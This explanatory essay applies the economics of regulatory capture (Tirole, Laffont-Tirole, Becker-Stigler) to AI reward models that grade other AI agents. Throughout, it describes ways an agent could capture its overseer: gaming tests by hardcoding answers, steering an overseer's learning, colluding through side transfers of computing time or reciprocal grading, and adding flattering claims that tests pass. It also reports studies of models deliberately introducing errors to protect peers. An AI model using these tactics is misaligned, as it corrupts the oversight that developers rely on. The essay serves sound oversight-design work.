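# Can AI agents capture the AI overseer that allocates their rewards?

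## What it means for an AI overseer to be captured

AI developers increasingly use AI systems to judge other AI systems. Typically, one language model writes code, a second model scores it, and a training program uses the scores to adjust the first model. Developers do this because human review is slow and costly, and a model that writes thousands of programs an hour needs a grader that can keep up. The arrangement raises the same old worry as a regulator inspecting firms or a supervisor rating staff, which is that those being judged may come to influence the judge.

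The designer is the person or organisation that the oversight is meant to serve, here the company that wants working code. Economists call the designer the "principal". The overseer is the system or person that judges agents and sets or influences their rewards, here the scoring model. Depending on their field, writers also call it a supervisor, regulator, auditor, monitor or planner. The overseen agent is the system or person whose rewards depend on the overseer, here the model that writes the code.

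Reinforcement learning, which is training that makes behaviour more likely when reward follows it, connects the two models. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper on public policy for reinforcement learning systems, point out that the procedure needs no initial definition of "good" behaviour. The reward has to supply one. It may be a simple measurement, such as the time someone spends watching a video, or a score from a reward model, which developers train to score another model's outputs. In the coding example, the first model's training teaches it about good code only through the second model's scores.

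An AI overseer is captured when the actions of the agents it oversees lead its decisions to serve them instead of the designer. If a scoring model overrates long programs from the start, an agent that happens to write long programs benefits by luck, without capturing the overseer. Capture begins when the agent's behaviour adapts to the fault or produces it.

### Four routes

An agent games the overseer when it exploits errors or gaps in the overseer's rule without changing the rule. Suppose the scoring model runs ten tests and rewards code that passes them. A program that stores the ten expected answers and prints them earns full marks but is useless. Gilbert and colleagues describe a commercial example, in which a recommender rewarded for time on site may find a policy that is optimal by that measure, although the users presumably came for something of value to their lives. In *Astra 6.2’s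 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's new Astra model seems very good at going after what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. This is one reviewer's impression, and no measurement supports it.

Authors disagree about whether gaming counts as capture. Some who treat reward models as regulators say it does. Others call it reward hacking and reserve "capture" for something else; Gilbert and colleagues list reward hacking and regulatory capture as separate risks. Either name works as long as it is clear that gaming leaves the rule unchanged, so the designer can in principle close the gap by rewriting it.

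An agent can steer an overseer only if the overseer learns. The agent behaves in a way that leads the overseer to learn a rule more favourable to the agent. Suppose the overseer sets next week's time allowance to the average of this week's times, and rewards agents that finish within it. If agents that could finish in six minutes take ten, they will get an allowance of ten minutes and can then earn the reward without hurrying. Each update follows the overseer's own procedure, so someone who checks the code for a mistake will find none. The problem is most serious for an incentive designer, a program trained to set rewards, taxes or payments for other learning agents, because it has to learn from the agents whose rewards it sets.

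Collusion is an understanding between overseer and agent from which both gain at the designer's expense. Suppose the coding agent controls a budget of computing time, and the scoring model does better in its own evaluations when it has more of it. The agent gives the scoring model some of this time, and the scoring model passes weak code. The computing time is a side transfer, which is something of value that passes between agent and overseer outside the designer's reward scheme. The agent's stake is what it gains if the overseer decides in its favour, and this limits how much it could profitably hand over. The comparison between stake and transfer is central to the economist Jean Tirole's model of a supervisor who can be bribed.

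The remaining route to capture is through whoever selects or funds the overseer. Suppose a vendor of coding agents can choose which of three scoring models certifies its product, and it picks the most lenient. That model applies its own rule without error and learns and receives nothing from the vendor, but the verdicts that customers see still serve the vendor's interests.

It matters which route was used, because a fix for one may not fix another. For example, a better scoring rule doesn't help if the vendor can choose another scorer, and a strict appointment procedure doesn't fix flaws in the rule. An audit is a costly check of an agent's output or an overseer's report against better information. It can expose any of the four routes, provided that someone has that information.

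### Where the idea comes from

Economists and political scientists developed the idea of capture to explain governments. The older public-interest view holds that governments regulate to correct recognisable market failures, and that they do so at low cost and usually with success. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, rejected this view in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain their regulation for themselves, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily" for the industry's benefit. He expected every industry with enough political power to use the state to keep competitors out, and to shape regulation to slow the growth of new firms.

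The explanation is that those with the most to gain from a rule have the most reason to lobby for it. A rule that raises taxi fares slightly costs each passenger little but may give each licence holder a living. Licence holders will therefore organise and lobby, while hardly any passenger will bother to object. Critics of the public-interest view also had historical evidence. In the United States, regulation of trucking and taxis kept prices high and new competitors out, although competition could have worked in those trades. In electricity, where monopoly would be expected, regulation seemed to have little effect on prices.

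That pattern suggests capture, but it does not show how the industry came to benefit. A firm can gain from a rule it never asked for, and a regulator can favour a firm by mistake, without any pressure. Likewise, an AI overseer's scores can favour the agents under it without the agents having caused this. To show capture, an investigator has to trace the favourable scores to something the agents did, ideally by changing what the agents can do and seeing whether the scores change.

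*Regulatory Capture* (2006), Ernesto Dal Bó's review of this literature, distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of the term. In the broad sense, capture is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, from taxes to foreign policy. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. Gaming, steering and collusion correspond to the narrow sense, because the agent influences its own overseer. Influence over selection and pay is closer to the broad sense, because it targets the institution that set up the oversight.

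Writers on regulation also distinguish capture through material gain from capture through ideas. Material gain includes bribes, campaign donations and the prospect of a well-paid job in the industry. Capture through ideas can happen without any payment, when a regulator of a highly technical industry depends on that industry for its experts and comes to see questions as they do. An AI overseer is in a comparable position if it learns what normal work looks like from the agents it grades.

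### The objection from self-interest

Stigler's firms want profit, and the officials in most capture theories want income, votes or a comfortable next job, so it is unclear whether these theories apply to software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a legal theory article, uses the economics of delegation to describe what can go wrong when people hand tasks to AI agents. The agent has information that its user lacks, it has discretion, and it may not be loyal. Kolt thinks this account of the problems applies to AI agents better than the usual remedies do. Incentive design, monitoring and enforcement may all fail, Kolt argues, on agents that make uninterpretable decisions and operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

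A more basic objection is that incentive theory predicts what people will do from what they prefer, and a language model may have no preferences in the relevant sense. An employee works harder for a bonus because the employee wants money, but a model has no rent to pay or career to protect. If it has no such preferences, it cannot "bribe" its grader, and designers cannot use theorems about bribery to predict what it will do.

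Training, however, uses reward differently. Suppose a coding model writes a plain fix nine times in ten, and otherwise writes an equally good fix with a confident comment that all tests pass. The scoring model gives the plain version 0.6 and the commented version 0.8, so the average reward is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62. A standard method of reinforcement learning compares each output with this average, making outputs above it more likely and outputs below it less likely. The commented fix scores 0.18 above the average and the plain one 0.02 below it, so on average each update makes the comment a little more common. After enough rounds, nearly every fix includes the comment, whether or not the tests pass. The calculation doesn't depend on what the model wants. An observer could still describe the resulting model as flattering its grader, and that description would predict its behaviour well.

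So the objection fails as a general defence, but the reply to it applies only while someone trains the agent, or selects among copies of it, using the overseer's verdicts. After training ends, a low score does not change the model, though a prompt telling the agent to score well may still affect its behaviour.

Whether training encourages steering also depends on the period over which it adds up reward. Many systems give later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a constant factor, the discount rate, for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 12% of an immediate one. Gaming raises reward immediately, so even short-sighted training will reinforce it. Steering often means giving up reward now, as the slow agent does this week, and gaining it only after the overseer has updated. Training that stops counting reward at the end of each task therefore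 doesn't reinforce steering. A developer can accidentally remove that protection, for example by running several agents for a month and keeping the one with the highest total reward.

Collusion also requires the overseer's behaviour to respond to something the agent can provide. An agent has little to offer a scoring model with fixed weights and no reward of its own. Designers, unlike governments, can decide whether the overseer has any interests an agent could appeal to. Influence over the overseer's appointment, by contrast, doesn't require any machine to learn. The vendor in the earlier example wants sales as any human seller does, so Stigler's theory applies to it without adjustment.

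### How good an overseer has to be

If training amplifies whatever earns reward, it matters a great deal where an overseer's scores differ from the designer's aims. *Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a condition under which these differences are harmless. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y, and B(y) the reward the overseer gives for it. If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, then an agent that maximises B also maximises U. "Efficient relative to the agent" means, roughly, that the overseer can make errors, but the agent cannot use anything it has worked out to predict their direction.

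An overseer can miss this standard even if it is smarter than the agent. In Arbital's example, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands in part of its solution. The designer values partial grids that extend to a full solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but its own solutions mostly do not match the agent's fragment, so it cannot tell, as the agent can, whether the fragment extends to a full solution. In a second example, pictures of cats may carry hidden messages. An overseer that cannot detect the messages has to give clean and tainted pictures the same score.

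A comment on the entry points out that the two examples need different remedies. The Sudoku agent can show the complete grid, and the overseer can reward it for doing so. There is no short proof that nothing is wrong with the cat picture. There may be a proof that something is wrong, but the agent that drew the picture gains no reward by providing it. The comment adds that most real work has arguments for and against it, so the designer still needs a way to elicit the arguments against.

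Developers don't need a judge when they can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy, and used public benchmarks to test whether each fix worked. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Agents can game a benchmark because it is a fixed rule, but the gains held up on another benchmark that was not used in the search.

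Much safety research offers no such yardstick. Deciding whether a proposed study is worth doing takes judgement, and a developer who wants AI systems to do this work at scale will want AI systems to judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well they judge now. Baig and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals for 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, strongly confident after discussion, had scored them at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, and a model is tested on whether it picks the proposal that the researcher preferred.

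Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The models scored from about 41% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, but only at its highest reasoning setting; at low effort it scored 48%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even 60% is near the limit of what guessing could produce. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they rank among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

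A better-equipped judge might do better than these scores suggest. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had too little time, about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 had too few tokens and no web search. The study's schedule supports the ten-minute figure, since it allowed 150 minutes of reading and discussion for every fifteen proposals.

The kind of error an overseer makes matters more for capture than its overall accuracy, because predictable mistakes accumulate over many rounds of training, while random ones tend to average out. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If it scored 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt, much worse than chance. This is probably because models give too much weight to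 how well a proposal answers the prompt, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those pairs.

An agent trained under such a judge could get more reward by echoing the question than by proposing a better idea. Baig and colleagues trained no agent against the judges, so this is an inference from the judges' errors. They also found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. This flaw is easier to manage because the designer controls the order and can average the results from both orders.

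Human judgement is a weak check on whether an AI overseer has been captured. Before any discussion or filtering for confidence, the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. A designer who audited an overseer by asking one researcher for a first opinion would find that the researcher and the overseer disagreed about half the time, and could not tell from that whether the agents had captured the overseer.

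## Tirole's model of a supervisor who can be bought

A designer who cannot reliably check an overseer's verdicts has to give the overseer an incentive to report honestly. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, asked what happens to that incentive when the agent can secretly offer the overseer something for a favourable report. He argued that economists could not treat a longer hierarchy as several pairs of one employer and one worker, for which they already had a theory, because in a chain of three, two members can form a coalition against the third. The paper began as an MIT working paper and appeared in a journal in 1986.

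### The engineer and the worker

Tirole's chain consists of a designer, an overseer and an agent, and only the agent produces anything. The agent chooses how much effort to make, which the designer cannot see. All three see some outcome, such as a delivery. The overseer also sees evidence about the agent's effort and reports on it to the designer, truthfully or not. A foreman has the overseer's role between a manager and a worker, as does a PhD adviser between the economics profession and a student.

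The designer can pay both the overseer and the agent, as a firm pays its foremen and its workers. Or the designer can pay only the overseer, who sets the agent's reward schedule and pays the agent, as a contractor does with a subcontractor. If the designer can see every payment and write contracts that depend on those payments, both arrangements can give everyone the same income, so the choice between them does not matter.

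In Tirole's main example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The employer sees only that the pieces have arrived and cannot tie pay to their true quality, perhaps because faults don't show up until later. A production engineer inspects a sample of fixed size and reports how many pieces in it are faulty. The engineer can understate this number but not overstate it, because the worker would demand to see the extra faulty pieces.

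Suppose the employer pays the worker 100, less 2 for each faulty piece that the engineer reports, and pays the engineer a flat wage of 50. The engineer finds five faulty pieces. If no money can pass secretly between engineer and worker, the engineer earns 50 whatever they report and has no reason to lie. The worker gets 90 and has a reason to be more careful next time. The employer only has to pay the engineer what another job would pay, and learns as much as if they had inspected the sample in person.

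### What hidden payments change

Tirole then allows the side transfers described in the previous section, which he calls hidden transfers. If the engineer reports no faults, the worker earns 100 instead of 90. The worker can pass 5 of the extra 10 to the engineer, and both are better off than under an honest report. The flat wage, which let the engineer report honestly without losing pay, also lets the engineer lie without losing pay.

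The employer could respond by paying the engineer a bonus for each fault reported. If the bonus is less than 2, the engineer and the worker still earn more together by hiding the faults. If it is more than 2, say 3, five reported faults add 15 to the engineer's pay and take only 10 from the worker's, so the pair profits from bad work. If it is exactly 2, the pair earns 150 in total whatever the engineer reports. The engineer can then promise in advance to refund the worker's deductions, and a worker who expects a refund has no reason to take care.

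Tirole proves this for any payment scheme the employer might try. The engineer and the worker choose the report that earns them the most money together, and split it. Because they can always report fewer faults than the engineer found, any report they could make about a better batch is also available for a worse one. Their best joint reward therefore never falls when quality falls, so the worker makes the minimum effort. The employer can do no better than pay a constant amount, which makes the engineer's report worthless. Tirole calls such a supervisor "completely useless", and the employer would save money by not hiring one.

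Tirole points out that this case is extreme because the employer sees only delivery. If the employer later sees something related to quality, such as customer returns, it can tie the engineer's pay to that, giving the engineer a reason to press the worker to do better.

In one special case, hidden transfers cost the designer nothing. Suppose the outcome is a sum of money that captures everything the designer cares about, and the overseer is risk-neutral, meaning it values a gamble at its average payoff. The designer can then take a fixed fee and leave the overseer with all remaining profit and loss. If the overseer accepts a bribe to overlook bad work, it bears the resulting loss. Tirole thinks most real supervisors are too risk-averse to accept this arrangement. A foreman, for example, would not want a wage that rose and fell with the factory's profits.

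An AI overseer need not be risk-averse, so a developer could try to train it on the final outcome alone. Measurement is more likely to be the obstacle, because a developer who cannot easily measure the outcome cannot base the overseer's reward on it. Tirole wrote the model about firms and governments, so applying it to AI is an inference.

### The price of disclosure

In the extreme case, everything the worker gives up reaches the engineer. Tirole and the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont later dropped that assumption in *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991), which studies a legislature that relies on an agency for information about a regulated monopoly. The firm can try to buy the agency's silence, but the agency gains less than the firm spends. A cash bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, and a gift such as an expensive dinner is worth less to an official than its price.

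Let k be the share of a side transfer that reaches the overseer. Laffont and Tirole express this as a cost to the firm, which must spend 1 + λ dollars for the agency to receive one dollar, so k = 1/(1 + λ). If the firm must spend two dollars, then λ = 1 and k = 0.5.

The condition for preventing a deal follows in three steps:

1. The agent will give up at most its stake, S, for the overseer's silence.
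2. Of that amount, at most k × S reaches the overseer.
3. An overseer that keeps quiet loses the reward R that the designer pays for disclosure. No deal can compensate it for this loss if R is at least k × S.

The designer therefore needs R ≥ k × S. Economists call a reward scheme that meets such a condition collusion-proof. When R equals k × S, the overseer is indifferent, and economists usually assume that it reports honestly, since any small extra reward would make it prefer honesty.

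The worker with five faulty pieces has a stake of 10. If k = 0.5, the worker can transfer at most 5 to the engineer, so a disclosure reward of 5 is enough. If the employer lowers the deduction for each faulty piece from 2 to 1.2, the stake falls to 6 and the necessary reward falls to 3.

| Agent's stake | Share that reaches the overseer (k) | Smallest reward that prevents a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
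| 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the top row, the designer pays the overseer 10 to withhold 10 from the agent, so the designer saves nothing. In the second row, the designer keeps 5. The overseer is useful again because the bribe loses value before it reaches the overseer. The method resembles an older proposal by Stigler and the economist Gary Becker to pay enforcers enough that they refuse bribes, but here the payment depends on what the overseer discloses.

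The condition covers deals that the two parties make after the overseer has found the evidence. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to deals made beforehand, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. Such deals can be harder to prevent. Suppose a careful worker still expects five faulty pieces, so the engineer expects to earn 5 in disclosure rewards. The worker can spend 10 to replace that income and avoid 10 in deductions. The worker breaks even on the payment, but can now also stop taking care because no one will look. The deal is therefore profitable for the pair, even though the disclosure reward met the condition.

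### Why the threat of capture weakens incentives

The designer has to pay the disclosure reward, but can reduce it by reducing the stake. In Laffont and Tirole's model, this is the main response to the threat of capture, and it makes the regulated firm less efficient. The firm may have good or bad technology. The legislature sees the firm's costs but cannot tell whether low costs come from good technology or hard work. The agency sometimes learns which technology the firm has and can prove it, and otherwise learns nothing.

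Suppose the firm makes six units. Without effort, each unit costs 20 with bad technology and 18 with good technology. Each step of effort lowers the unit cost by 1, and e steps cost the managers e²/2. The legislature covers the production costs and compensates the managers for their effort. If it asks a firm with bad technology for six steps, the unit cost falls to 14 and the compensation is 6²/2 = 18. A firm with good technology can reach 14 in four steps, which cost its managers only 4²/2 = 8. If the agency stays silent about the good technology, the firm can pass for one with bad technology, collect 18 and keep the difference of 10.

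If the legislature instead asks for only four steps, the unit cost becomes 16 and the compensation becomes 8. A firm with good technology can match this in two steps, with effort worth 2, so its stake falls to 6. With k = 0.5, the disclosure reward falls from 5 to 3. However, a firm with bad technology now works less than it should. Its production costs rise by 12 and its managers save 10 in effort, so society loses 2.

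That loss occurs only when the firm has bad technology and the agency has learned nothing. If the agency can prove what technology the firm has, the legislature asks for full effort. In return for accepting the loss, the legislature saves 2 on each disclosure reward and 4 on each firm with good technology that the agency fails to identify. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common each case is. Even if no one could bribe the agency, the legislature would ask for somewhat less than full effort, because it dislikes overpaying firms with good technology. The possibility of bribery leads it to ask for even less.

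The resulting contract has low-powered incentives, meaning that the firm's reward depends less on its costs. It is closer to a contract that reimburses the firm's spending and adds a fee. Being able to bribe the agency can hurt the firm, because a firm with good technology earns less than it would if everyone knew that the agency was incorruptible.

For an AI system, the equivalent would be to narrow the reward gap between work that passes and work that fails. The agent would then have less to gain from a corrupt overseer, but its training would also push it less strongly towards good work. Narrowing the gap would have no effect in training methods that divide the scores by their spread before using them, because this cancels any uniform reduction. A designer using such a method could instead divide the decision among several overseers, so that less depends on each verdict, but this would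 not help if the agent could make one deal with all of them.

Tirole gives a related reason why firms often give a supervisor a fixed amount to divide among several workers, such as one promotion or a set of grades with a fixed average. The supervisor then can't favour all the workers at once. The training method in the previous section has a similar effect. It compares each output with the average score, so leniency that raises all scores equally makes no difference. Favouritism towards some agents is still possible, just as Tirole notes that human supervisors may collude with some of their workers at the expense of the others.

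### Evidence that can be hidden and evidence that can be forged

The disclosure reward is safe only if the overseer cannot invent something to disclose. Laffont and Tirole assume hard information, which the agency can withhold but cannot make up. Economists call information soft when an overseer can report anything and no one can check it. Tirole's engineer is close to the hard case, since the worker can challenge invented faults. In software, a failing test that anyone can rerun is hard evidence, while a score of four out of ten for clarity is soft.

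If the engineer could forge faults, a bonus of 1 for each fault would give the engineer a reason to report faults in perfect pieces. The engineer could also blackmail the worker by threatening to report a forged fault. A designer who rewards an AI overseer for each problem it finds should therefore expect false alarms about problems the designer cannot confirm.

Hard information also limits who can profit from influencing the overseer. An agency that can only disclose or keep quiet can sell only its silence, so only groups that benefit from an uninformed legislature would bribe it. Laffont and Tirole illustrate this with a polluting firm. An uninformed legislature sets weaker incentives, which lead to higher costs and lower output. The firm gains because it is overpaid, and people living near the factory gain because lower output means less pollution. Both groups would pay for silence, although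 they might oppose each other on everything else. Customers want high output, so they want the legislature to be informed and have no reason to bribe the agency.

Later economists studied the harder case, in which the supervisor can report anything and side transfers keep their full value. In *Weak Ex Ante Collusion and Design of Supervisory Institutions*, Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2014) let the supervisor and the agent agree both on what to report and on whether to take part. They find that hiring the supervisor is still worthwhile, unlike in Tirole's extreme case. In their model, the agent knows its costs exactly but the supervisor has only a rough idea of them, so the two bargain with unequal information. The designer can use this to make their deals less effective.

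In the same model, leaving everything to the supervisor is worse than having no supervisor. If the designer deals only with the supervisor, who then deals with the agent, the supervisor and the agent each keep a margin for themselves. Delegation works if the agent can appeal directly to the designer. No agent in the model ever appeals, but the option to appeal strengthens the agent's position against the supervisor, which benefits the designer. Mookherjee and colleagues give the example of taxpayers who can contest an assessment.

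A coding agent could appeal in this way by giving the designer a test that shows its program works. It is less clear how an appeal would work for research proposals, because the experienced researchers whom Baig and colleagues recruited often disagreed about them. An appeal also wouldn't correct a verdict that is too favourable, since the agent that received it has no reason to complain.

### What one program could give another

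Tirole models hidden transfers as money to keep the mathematics simple, but he thinks most of them take other forms, because money leaves evidence. Workers can do their foreman a favour by not striking or complaining. Defence contractors give jobs to the officials who dealt with them, and in some countries doctoral students write papers for their advisers. The designer may see such a favour without being able to prove anything, since a contractor can always say it hired the official for talent.

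Tirole's evidence that supervisors side with the people below them consists mostly of examples of this kind, including a sociologist's studies of French workplaces. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, cite later, more systematic evidence from Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of examiners at the US patent office. The examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them, and other patent holders cited those patents less often. The difference was smaller when a recession made hiring unlikely, which suggests that the prospect of a job contributed to it.

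An agent may have things to offer an AI overseer besides the computing time in the previous section's example. If a designer lowers the overseer's reward whenever an agent disputes its verdict, an agent can help the overseer by never disputing lenient verdicts, much as workers help a foreman by not complaining. If two models take turns grading each other, each can return the other's generous scores. If the overseer is penalized for long reasoning, an agent can submit work that looks easy to approve. These examples are inferences from Tirole's model. A designer could look for others by listing everything that raises the overseer's reward and checking which items an agent can affect.

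For programs, k becomes an exchange rate between the agent's reward and the overseer's, and it could be higher than it is among people. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the risk of prosecution and an official's sense of public duty help keep k low, but neither may apply to a program. Programs can also transfer computing time to each other without loss, which would put k near 1, where disclosure rewards save the designer nothing. If the designer closes every channel, k falls to zero and a flat reward is enough, as it was for the engineer before hidden payments.

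No court will enforce the deal, so even when it is profitable, both sides need another reason to keep it. Tirole thinks that repeated dealings usually provide that reason, and that organisations move supervisors between posts partly to prevent such dealings. De Chiara and Schwarz study a firm that faces a series of regulators, each in office for a short time. A secret bribe fails in their model. A firm that promised to pay after a favourable report would have no reason to do so, since later regulators would never know, and a regulator paid in advance would have no reason to give the report. A well-paid job for the regulator works better because later regulators can see it and learn that the firm rewards leniency. The firm must also care enough about future decisions to keep paying.

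If this carries over to AI systems, the danger depends partly on what overseers remember. An overseer that starts each task with no record of earlier ones cannot learn that leniency is rewarded, unless training has already taught it. An overseer that reads a shared log of past tasks can learn this even if the log contains nothing improper. De Chiara and Schwarz also find that barring regulators from the industry only after a report that disclosed nothing is usually better than barring all regulators. The equivalent for an AI overseer would be to withhold a benefit, such as computing time provided by the agent, only when the overseer's verdict favoured that agent.

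Rotation may work less well for AI overseers than for human ones. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list staff rotation among the measures that human agencies use to keep overseers from growing too close to the firms they regulate. They also note that developers can easily copy, slightly modify or restart an AI agent, which makes it hard to say when one agent has become another. Replacing an AI overseer with a copy of itself would do little to interrupt collusion, because the copy will probably respond to the same offer in the same way, whereas a new human inspector brings different habits and acquaintances.

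An overseer may also favour an agent without receiving anything in return. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that language models sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked, for example by deliberately introducing errors into their responses. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, supports the finding, but the models were about as protective of human employees who might be fired, so the behaviour does not seem to be specific to other models.

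Mookherjee and colleagues show that the designer is worse off if the supervisor cares about the agent's welfare. Something similar could happen with an AI overseer that has no feelings for the agent, for example if a developer trains both partly on a shared team score. Suppose the overseer's reward rises by half of whatever the agent gains. With a stake of 10, the overseer gains 5 by staying silent even if k is zero, so the designer must still offer it a reward of 5 for disclosure, even after closing every channel for side transfers.

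## Becker and Stigler's proposal for keeping enforcers honest

About a decade before Tirole wrote, Stigler and Gary Becker proposed keeping law enforcers honest by giving them jobs they would not want to lose. The proposal filled a gap in Becker's own theory of punishment, which assumed that whoever catches an offender will report the offence.

### Rare checks and large fines

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. In this theory, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. Offenders need no special motives, only different costs and benefits from other people.

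Let p be the probability that an inspector catches a violation, and F the fine. A risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, gains nothing from a violation if p × F is at least as large as the benefit. Suppose a factory saves 10 by dumping waste in a river. The state can deter it by catching half of all violations and fining 20, or by catching one in ten and fining 100. The expected fine is 10 either way, but the second policy needs perhaps a fifth as many inspectors. A large fine costs society almost nothing, because the factory's money goes to someone else, while every inspection uses up an inspector's time. Becker concludes that if offenders are risk-neutral, the state should reduce p as close to zero as it can and raise F to compensate.

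Becker's own evidence was against this extreme. Two studies of seven felonies in the United States usually found that offenders responded more to the chance of punishment than to its size, as people who enjoy risk do. If offenders do like risk, the best p is well above zero. Becker adds that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

Rare, severe penalties have another weakness when the offender is a program under training. Becker assumes that offenders weigh the odds of punishment before acting, but reinforcement learning changes a program only through the rewards it receives. If an overseer catches one violation in a hundred, an agent that commits a hundred of them has about a 37% chance of never being penalised, and by then training may have made the violation a habit. This inference from how the training works would favour more frequent checks than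 Becker's formula does.

### How a bribe undoes the fine

The two policies for the factory stop being equivalent once the inspector can take bribes, because a larger fine gives the factory more reason to offer one. Suppose the inspector would risk the job for a bribe of 30 or more. If the fine is 20, the factory would rather pay the fine than a bribe that large. If the fine is 100, the factory will pay any bribe below 100, so a bribe of 50 suits both sides. The factory now expects to lose 0.1 × 50 = 5 by dumping, which is less than the 10 it saves.

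Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, assume that the bribe is a constant share of the fine, and that this share depends on how well each side bargains. They consider raising the fine to make up for bribery. If offenders pay a bribe of 50 to avoid a fine of 100, the state could raise the fine to 200. The bribe would then rise to 100, and offenders would lose as much as the state originally intended.

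This sometimes works, but a state that has followed Becker's advice can't do it, because it has already set the fine at the most that offenders can pay. Where the fine can still be raised, doubling it also doubles the penalty for people who have no chance to bribe anyone, and may deter them too much. The factory that can bribe its inspector then expects to lose 10 by dumping, but a factory with an honest inspector expects to lose 20.

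Polinsky and Shavell nevertheless find that the largest possible fine remains best in their basic model, because a larger fine leads to a larger bribe, which deters more. The state in their model wants only to prevent violations at low cost. A designer may also need truthful reports, for example to decide which programs to release, and a larger bribe does not make up for losing them.

### The wage premium

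Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, propose to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, and to dismiss those who take bribes. Let v be the wage the inspector could earn in another job, m the premium on top of it, and b the bribe. Let q be the chance that the state detects the bribe, as distinct from p, the chance that the inspector catches the factory. An inspector whom the state detects loses both the job and the bribe, and goes to work elsewhere for v. The necessary premium follows in three steps:

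1. An honest inspector earns v + m.
2. An inspector who takes the bribe earns v + m + b with probability 1 − q, and v with probability q. The average is v + (1 − q)(m + b).
3. Honesty pays at least as well if m ≥ (1 − q)(m + b), which simplifies to m ≥ b(1 − q)/q.

For a bribe of 10, the premium must be at least 40 if the state detects one bribe in five, and at least 10 if it detects half.

| Chance of detecting the bribe (q) | Premium against a bribe of 10 | Premium against a bribe of 50 |
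|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 190 | 950 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The table shows how larger fines affect what a state spends on corruptible inspectors. If the bribe is half the fine, raising the fine from 20 to 100 raises the bribe from 10 to 50 and multiplies each inspector's premium by five. Because the state can check less often, it needs only a fifth as many inspectors, so it spends less on ordinary wages but the same total on premiums.

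The premium also depends on someone detecting bribes. Polinsky and Shavell assume, for simplicity, that the officials who look for bribery cannot be bribed themselves. Without that assumption, those officials need premiums too, and someone has to check on them.

### Taking the premium back

A premium of 40 a year would make inspectors rich at public expense, and people would compete for the job. Becker and Stigler therefore propose an entry bond, which new inspectors pay when they start and forfeit if the state dismisses them for corruption.

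Suppose q is 0.2, the bribe is 10 and the interest rate is 5%. In the last year before retirement, the premium has to be the full 40, because the inspector has no later pay to lose. A year earlier, an inspector who takes a bribe also risks losing that final 40, which is worth 38.1 after discounting, so the premium for that year only needs to be 1.9. It is also 1.9 in every earlier year. The inspector therefore earns slightly more than the going wage until the end, then collects a lump sum, like a pension.

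Together, these payments are worth exactly 40 at the start of the career, however long it lasts. The state can recover that amount in advance by charging an entry fee of 40. An honest inspector then ends up no better off than in another job, but has 40 to lose at every point in the career.

The bond only works if the inspector has 40 upfront, or 200 if large fines have pushed the bribe up to 50. The inspector also has to trust the state not to invent a charge of corruption and keep the bond.

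Inspectors need a premium or a bond because the state cannot take from them more than they have. Polinsky and Shavell describe higher wages as a way to raise the largest penalty an enforcer can suffer. This limit may not apply to an AI overseer, because its reward is a number. A designer could subtract 40 from it whenever an audit exposes a corrupt verdict, without adding any reward in other cases. Dismissal would be a weaker threat, because it deters a program only if its training counts rewards from later tasks. Either way, the designer has to detect corrupt verdicts, and the necessary penalty grows as q falls, just as the premium does.

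### Inspectors with no reason to look

The wage premium removes a reason to lie about violations, but it doesn't give inspectors a reason to find them. An inspector who never visits a factory will never be caught taking a bribe, and therefore receives the same premium as one who works hard and reports every violation.

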